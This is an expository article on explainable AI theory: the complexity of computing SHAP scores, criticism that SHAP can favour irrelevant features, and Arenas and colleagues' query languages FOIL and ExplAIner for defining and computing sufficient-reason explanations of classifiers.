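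Just deciding which of two features has the higher SHAP score is also hard for monotone DNF formulas with up to three variables per term, because a fast way to compare scores could be used to approximate an unknown score by placing it between known ones.

All of this concerns relative error. If a small additive error is acceptable, sampling works for any model one can run. Each sample starts with a random input and a random order of the features. One sets the features before x in that order to the instance's values, then records how the output changes when x is set to its value too. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the average of about 106,000 such samples is within 0.01 of the true score with 99 percent probability, however many features there are. Such an estimate can't certify that a score is zero or rank two nearly equal scores. But the scores in the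 clique construction are exponentially small, and a bank doesn't need that much precision to tell whether income moved a decision by 0.3 or by 0.03.

### Correlated features

At about the same time, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved a more general theorem in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. If the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. This holds for any function whose features each take finitely many values, including functions that output a number.

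One direction of the theorem follows from the sum of the scores, and the other from altering the probabilities. Suppose each feature independently takes the instance's value with probability z/(1+z), and is otherwise random as before. The expected output is then a weighted average of the values v(S), in which each set S of k features has weight zᵏ/(1+z)ⁿ. Repeating the calculation for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which can be solved for the total of v(S) over all sets of each size. Arenas and colleagues compute the same totals gate by gate, which is more direct but works for fewer models.

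SHAP scores are easy to compute for linear regression and for forests that average the outputs of their trees. Surprisingly, they are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, even under the uniform distribution.

SHAP scores can be much harder to compute when the features are not independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others and there are no further dependencies. Under this distribution, deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a threshold is NP-hard even for a model that outputs the value of that one feature. They write that this "ruins any hope of achieving tractability by restricting the function".

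Computing SHAP scores is still #P-hard when the training data itself is used as the distribution, even though one pass through the data gives the expected output. The problem that TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for decision trees, is meant to solve is also #P-hard. Its designers described it as exact and fast, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample and prove that no repair can make it both, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast algorithms. The guarantee for decision trees therefore assumes that features are independent.

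Later work identifies more tractable and intractable cases. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) considers feature distributions given by hidden Markov models, which generate features in sequence from an unobserved state. Under these distributions, the standard scores are #P-hard for ensembles of decision trees. For recurrent neural networks with ReLU units, they are NP-hard even if the features are independent.

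In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk (2025) finds that parallel computers can calculate SHAP scores in polylogarithmic time for tensor trains, a class of models built from chains of small arrays. The result also applies to decision trees, tree ensembles and linear recurrent networks. For binarized neural networks, the scores are easy to compute if the network's width is fixed, but hard to compute even if its depth is constant.

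### Compiling a neural network

A model that isn't a suitable circuit may be equivalent to one. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this idea to a binary neural network, whose weights and inputs take only two values. They trained it on California census data to predict whether house prices in an area are above average. The network had 13 yes/no inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons.

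They first turned the network into a logical formula with 2,391 clauses, which took 1.3 hours. Converting that into a deterministic and decomposable circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. The algorithm of Arenas and colleagues then computed all the scores for 100 inputs in 4.2 minutes. Applying the SHAP formula directly to the network took 7.7 hours and gave identical scores.

If many people need explanations from the same model, the time saved soon exceeds the time spent on compilation. But a network with 13 inputs has only 8,192 possible combinations of input values, fewer than the circuit has nodes, and a better method of enumeration could have found every v(S) with about 50,000 additions per instance. The experiment confirms that the pipeline works but doesn't show that it scales to larger networks. The first step takes exponential time in the worst case. The time needed for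 the second depends on the formula's tree-width, a measure of how entangled its variables are, which was 12 here, the highest possible value for 13 variables.

Researchers have also used knowledge compilation to apply these ideas to databases. There the players are the rows, and a row's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to a query's answer. Arenas and colleagues report that Daniel Deutch, Nave Frost, Benny Kimelfeld and Monet built on the conference version of the SHAP paper to compute these values with similar circuit techniques.

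### The dispute over irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that even exact SHAP scores can mislead, because they can give weight to irrelevant features, meaning those that belong to no minimal sufficient reason. The paper (1,0,1,1) has only one minimal sufficient reason, {fg, nf, na}, so dtr is irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is −9/64.

In one example, an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP score. The model accepts an input if and only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1, so it rejects the instance with four zeros. The zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this rejection whatever the value of feature 1. Yet feature 1 scores 0.17, while the other three score about −0.12 each.

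Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one on at least one instance. An irrelevant feature has the highest score far less often, in 1,664 of about a million pairs of function and instance.

Most of these functions are unlike any model that someone would train, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 151 of 768 instances for a medical tree, and on 82 of 486 for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. They used the exact algorithm of Arenas and colleagues, so sampling error can't explain the results. They also report that exact scores had little to no correlation with the output of the SHAP software in earlier experiments. If this holds up, it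 supports Arenas's case against explanations without guarantees.

One reply is that relevance and SHAP measure different things, as the table for dtr shows. Its last row is 0 because dtr makes no difference once the other three features are known. The whole score comes from the earlier rows, where the lack of a deep result lowers the paper's chances. On this reading, −9/64 correctly indicates that the model accepted the paper despite this feature. The score also doesn't violate Shapley's axiom that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because that axiom covers only features that never change the expected output.

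Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people will read the scores as importance for the decision at hand. They construct classifiers in which a crucial feature scores 0 and a feature that plays no part in explaining or changing the decision gets the top score. They also reject switching to scores that compare the instance with a fixed baseline input, because they found even more problems with those in their first experiments. Their criticism seems right about SHAP as a ranking of what decided a particular case. It is weaker against SHAP as a summary of average effects, but users who see only a bar chart of scores may not know which of the two they are getting.

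Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that the problem comes from averaging over all sets of features, including some that should not count. They mention an alternative measure that respects relevance, but leave its relation to Shapley values open. A simple option is to change the game so that a set is worth 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. For the paper (1,0,1,1), fg, nf and na would then score 1/3 each and dtr would score 0. However, the score would no longer show that the missing theoretical result counted against the paper, and the circuit algorithm doesn't compute it because it works with averages.

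## A query language for explanations, from FOIL to ExplAIner

A rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest change that would get the loan, while an auditor may want to know whether marital status can ever affect a decision. No single notion of explanation serves both, so Arenas thinks of explainability as an interactive process. Researchers keep proposing new notions, each with its own algorithm. In a 2024 talk at the Symposium on Principles of Database Systems, Arenas proposed a query language instead. Users would write down which explanation they want, and the system would work out how to find it, as a database system does with records.

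He lists eight criteria for such a language. It should be declarative, meaning that users describe the explanation they want without saying how to compute it, and its syntax should be simple and build on well-known query languages. It should cover the common notions of explanation, let users combine them, and let users explore and filter the results when a decision has many explanations. Each notion should have one fixed query that works for every model, whatever the model's size. Finally, the system should be able to check a proposed explanation efficiently and to find one efficiently.

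Arenas measures the difficulty of evaluating a query by its data complexity, in which the query stays fixed while the model and the instance grow. He would like polynomial time but accepts Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. In practice, a SAT solver takes the oracle's place and is called only polynomially many times. Arenas accepts this class because some explanation tasks are hard in any language, and because SAT solvers have worked well on them. Decision trees are also small compared with databases, so an algorithm that is too slow for a table with a billion rows may be fast enough for a tree with a thousand nodes.

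### FOIL

Arenas and colleagues had already proposed a basic language in 2021, called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). First-order logic builds formulas from basic predicates using "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). In FOIL the variables stand for partial instances, and there are two predicates:

- Pos(x) is true if x is an instance with no undefined features and the model accepts it.
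- x ⊆ y is true if y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1,1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,0,1).

The conference's classifier has 3⁴ = 81 partial instances. One can picture them as entries in a database, but a practical algorithm must avoid writing it out, because its size grows as 3ⁿ for n features.

A first useful formula is Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y). It means that nothing extends x except x itself, so x has no undefined features. Sufficient reasons are then easy to define:

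SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [ (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)) ]

Read aloud: "x is a full instance, y is a part of x, and every completion z of y gets the same answer as x." For minimal sufficient reasons, one adds a condition:

MinimalSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z [ (z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z)) → z = y ]

The formula means that y is a sufficient reason for x and no smaller part of y is.

Users can combine such formulas freely. Let a be the paper with all four merits, (1,1,1,1), and b the paper that lacks only a deep theoretical result, (1,0,1,1). The model accepts both.

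- **An explanation that both papers share:** MinimalSR(a, y) ∧ MinimalSR(b, y). The only answer is (1,⊥,1,1), which means following the guidelines and having a new framework and nice applications.
- **An explanation that holds only for a:** MinimalSR(a, y) ∧ ¬MinimalSR(b, y). The only answer is (1,1,⊥,⊥), which means following the guidelines and having a deep result.

FOIL can also express a simple test for bias that checks whether changing only protected features, such as gender or marital status, can reverse a decision. Arenas and colleagues note that this test misses many other forms of unfairness.

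Some FOIL queries are hard even for decision trees. Call an instance stable if no single flip changes the model's answer. Arenas and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide, for a decision tree or an OBDD, whether a partial instance has a completion that is both accepted and stable. (For the conference's classifier the answer is always no, because it rejects any paper that ignores the guidelines.)

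They also show that queries with only existential or only universal quantifiers take polynomial time on trees and OBDDs, but a purely existential query can't even express Full. Adding Full and predicates for "the model accepts every completion" and "the model rejects every completion" makes these queries more useful. They remain easy for perceptrons but become NP-hard for trees and OBDDs. Every FOIL query takes polynomial time if the model is restricted to OBDDs in which each path tests all the features and the number of nodes per feature stays below a fixed bound.

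The 2021 paper includes a prototype, which Arenas and colleagues tested with 60 random queries on 24 decision trees. The trees had 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, the average query took 0.213 seconds and none took more than 2.5 seconds. Query time depended most on the number of features. But the prototype handles only the existential and universal queries that have a polynomial-time algorithm, so the test doesn't show how FOIL performs on hard queries.

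They also built a language on top of FOIL that is easier to use, with named features and numerical comparisons. A user can ask whether a model ever predicts good grades for a student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home. The system converts numbers into yes/no features using the thresholds in the tree and the query. If the tree splits ages at 16 and 24 and the query uses 18, four age ranges are enough. Each of twenty handwritten queries took less than a second on trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on real student data.

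### Why FOIL is not enough

FOIL fails Arenas's criteria in two ways. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024) proves both failures. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, July 2026) repeats the proofs and proposes a more general replacement, the language ExplAIner.

No FOIL formula defines minimum sufficient reasons, even when every model is a decision tree. The proof uses models whose features form two blocks and which accept an instance if all the features in at least one block are 1. The instance with all 1s has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, one for each block. The second block is a minimum sufficient reason if the blocks are the same size, but not if it has one more feature than the first.

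Suppose some FOIL formula defined minimum sufficient reasons. It would have a fixed number of nested quantifiers. Each quantifier introduces one more partial instance, which divides a block into the features it sets to 1, those it sets to 0 and those it leaves undefined. With a fixed number of these divisions, the formula can distinguish block sizes only up to some limit. If both blocks are large enough, the formula has the same truth value whether they are equal in size or differ by one. But the correct answers differ in these two cases, so no such formula exists.

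For any fixed number of features, one could write a FOIL formula that works, because a long enough formula can count that far. Such a formula doesn't meet the criterion that one query must work for models of every size.

FOIL's other failure is that some of its queries are too hard to evaluate. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and Σ₂ᵖ, and each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Arenas and colleagues prove that every fixed FOIL query stays within some level of the hierarchy, but that for every level there is a FOIL query that is at least that hard on decision trees. In the proof, they encode games in which two players take turns setting blocks of features, one trying to get the instance accepted and the other to get it rejected. Polynomially many calls to a SAT solver are not enough for such queries unless the hierarchy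 collapses to one of its lower levels, which few complexity theorists expect.

### From decision trees to ExplAIner

To fix the first failure, Arenas and colleagues add a predicate that compares sizes: x ⪯ y is true if x has at most as many defined features as y. With x ≺ y for "strictly fewer", a minimum sufficient reason is easy to define:

MinimumSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z ( z ≺ y → ¬SR(x, z) )

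This addition can only make FOIL harder to evaluate, so Arenas and colleagues also restrict the quantifiers. In the 2023 version, a basic language called DT-FOIL lets variables range only over the nodes and accepting leaves of a decision tree. A tree has few of these compared with its partial instances, so every query takes polynomial time. For example, one can check whether the tree accepts every completion of x by looking at all the leaves that x could still reach. Assuming P ≠ NP, DT-FOIL can't define minimum sufficient reasons, so they add limited forms of unrestricted quantification and minimization.

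That language works only for trees. In a 2025 talk, Arenas described a version that avoids this limit by quantifying over single feature values instead of nodes. It also has two basic predicates about the model: AllPos(x), which is true if the model accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x), which is true if the model rejects every completion.

ExplAIner develops this idea in three layers:

- **The atomic layer** contains all first-order formulas that use only ⊆ and ⪯. They compare partial instances without referring to the model.
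- **The quantified layer** adds AllPos and AllNeg. Its formulas may use "there is" freely, but "for all" only over partial instances with a single defined feature. A model with n features has just 2n of these.
- **The top layer** combines formulas from the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not". Negating "there is" gives an unrestricted "for all", which MinimumSR needs, but a query still can't alternate between the two unrestricted quantifiers.

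Any fixed atomic formula takes polynomial time to evaluate, even though its quantifiers range over exponentially many partial instances. Its truth depends only on how many features have each combination of values. For (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,0,1,1), one feature has the values 1 and 1, one has 1 and 0, and two have ⊥ and 1. The first instance is not part of the second because one feature has 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Arenas and colleagues translate each atomic formula into a statement about such counts in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. They then use a classic theorem to remove the quantifiers, which leaves a fixed set of simple tests.

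If AllPos and AllNeg also take polynomial time, every query in the quantified layer is in NP, since the partial instances that make it true serve as a short proof. Queries in the top layer are then in the Boolean hierarchy, which consists of the problems one can solve by combining the answers to a fixed number of NP problems with "and", "or" and "not". One such problem is deciding whether one formula is satisfiable and another is not. A fixed ExplAIner query therefore needs only a fixed number of SAT-solver calls, however large the model is. For each level of the hierarchy, some ExplAIner query is hard for that level on decision trees.

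Suppose a user wants to check whether (1,⊥,1,1) is a minimum sufficient reason for the paper with all four merits. On a decision tree, checking that it is sufficient doesn't require a solver. A single solver call then searches for a sufficient reason with fewer features and finds (1,1,⊥,⊥), so (1,⊥,1,1) is not minimum.

### Finding an explanation

Checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding one. Arenas and colleagues construct an ExplAIner query whose answers no algorithm can compute with polynomially many oracle calls, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Searching for an answer adds a "there is" before the query's "for all", which brings back the alternation of quantifiers that ExplAIner forbids.

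They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for computing explanations. A user gives a condition from the quantified layer and an order from the atomic layer, and the system returns a partial instance that is minimal in that order among those that meet the condition. With "sufficient reason" as the condition, the order ⊂ ("is a proper part of") gives minimal sufficient reasons and ≺ gives minimum ones.

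The algorithm first uses the solver to find any partial instance that meets the condition, fixing one feature at a time with at most two calls per feature. It then repeatedly searches for a better one until none exists. For the paper with all four merits, it might start with the whole instance, improve it to (1,⊥,1,1) and then to (1,1,⊥,⊥), and stop when the solver finds nothing smaller. The number of improvements is always polynomial, because Arenas and colleagues prove that every order from the atomic layer has chains of at most polynomial length.

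Opt-FOIL meets several of Arenas's other criteria. Once a user has the reason (1,1,⊥,⊥), they can ask for another that doesn't contain it and get (1,⊥,1,1). They can look for a reason common to two instances, or compare explanations using an order that disregards a feature such as gender. Reversing an order turns a query for a smallest change into a query for the largest change that leaves the decision the same.

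### The link to knowledge compilation

The results hold for every class of models on which AllPos and AllNeg can be evaluated in polynomial time. AllPos holds for x if the model is always true once the defined features of x are fixed, and AllNeg holds if it is always false. Both can be checked in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits, so the results cover these circuits as well as decision trees, OBDDs and FBDDs. They also cover Horn formulas, formulas with at most two literals per clause, and perceptrons, where each feature contributes to the score separately.

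For formulas in conjunctive normal form (an AND of ORs), AllPos is easy to evaluate but AllNeg is coNP-complete. The guarantee still holds for queries that don't use AllNeg, including minimum change required.

ExplAIner thus separates the definition of an explanation from the representation of the model. FOIL did this too, but evaluating its queries took an unmanageable amount of computation, and the 2023 language gave up this separation to gain speed. The separation lets one compiled circuit serve many purposes. For example, the circuit that Bertossi and León built from a small neural network to compute SHAP scores would also support every ExplAIner query.

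### The implementation

*EXPLAINER* reports no experiments, so the practical evidence comes from the 2023 language for decision trees. Arenas and colleagues wrote a program that simplifies a query, translates it and the tree into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a SAT solver. According to Arenas, they used YalSAT to find solutions and Kissat to prove that none exist.

They tested it on trees trained on random data, averaging each measurement over 8 instances and 24 datasets. Queries took on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The time to find minimal sufficient reasons depended strongly on tree size, while the time to find the largest change that preserves a decision seemed to depend only on the number of features.

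They also ran queries on 500-leaf trees trained on the same kind of digit images as in the 2022 experiments. Adding one white pixel to a picture of a 3 changed its classification, while flipping every pixel in a picture of an 8 left its classification unchanged. Another query showed that a tree that recognizes the digit 1 needed only pixels near the center of the image, so cropping the borders would not affect the tree's decisions. These answers reveal weaknesses in the trees that measuring accuracy alone could miss.

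The program handles every query in the paper but not the whole language. All atomic formulas can be evaluated in polynomial time in theory, but the general algorithm has such large constants that it is useless in practice. The programmers therefore had to write an efficient translation for each common predicate by hand. The program also requires queries at compile time, so users can't type in a new one while it runs. The 2021 prototype was closer to what Arenas wants in this respect, but it could evaluate fewer kinds of query.

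### What users would still need

Arenas leaves open how to present an explanation, how much detail each user needs, and what would make a query language user-friendly. The experiments measure running time, not whether people can write the queries or understand the answers, so they leave these questions unanswered. A bank customer is unlikely to write formulas with quantifiers. More plausibly, specialists would write the queries once and offer them to customers as a menu, while auditors and developers would still have the freedom that Arenas wants.

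The drawback of that freedom is that whoever picks the query also picks which true explanation people see. In Arenas's loan example, income, credit history and low debt together guarantee approval, and so do income and collateral. A bank could report whichever reason it preferred.

Arenas also asks how to prove to a user that an explanation is trustworthy. Even on a tree, it is hard to check that no smaller sufficient reason exists, because the claim relies on a solver's failure to find one. Many SAT solvers can output a proof that a formula has no solution, which a separate program can check, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes in translating the query into the formula. He suggests that research on data provenance, which traces where a database answer came from, could help.

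The languages also don't account for probability. AllPos covers every completion, however unrealistic, and the languages have no way to count completions or weight them by likelihood, so they can't handle SHAP scores or reasons that hold 95 percent of the time. Arenas wants to add a probability distribution over the features and allow classifiers that output probabilities. He thinks probabilistic circuits, a generalization of Boolean circuits, are the right model for this.

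The guarantees also don't extend to neural networks in general, because AllPos and AllNeg can't be evaluated quickly on them. A user can still write the same ExplAIner query for a network, with an equally exact meaning, but polynomially many SAT-solver calls may not be enough to answer it.
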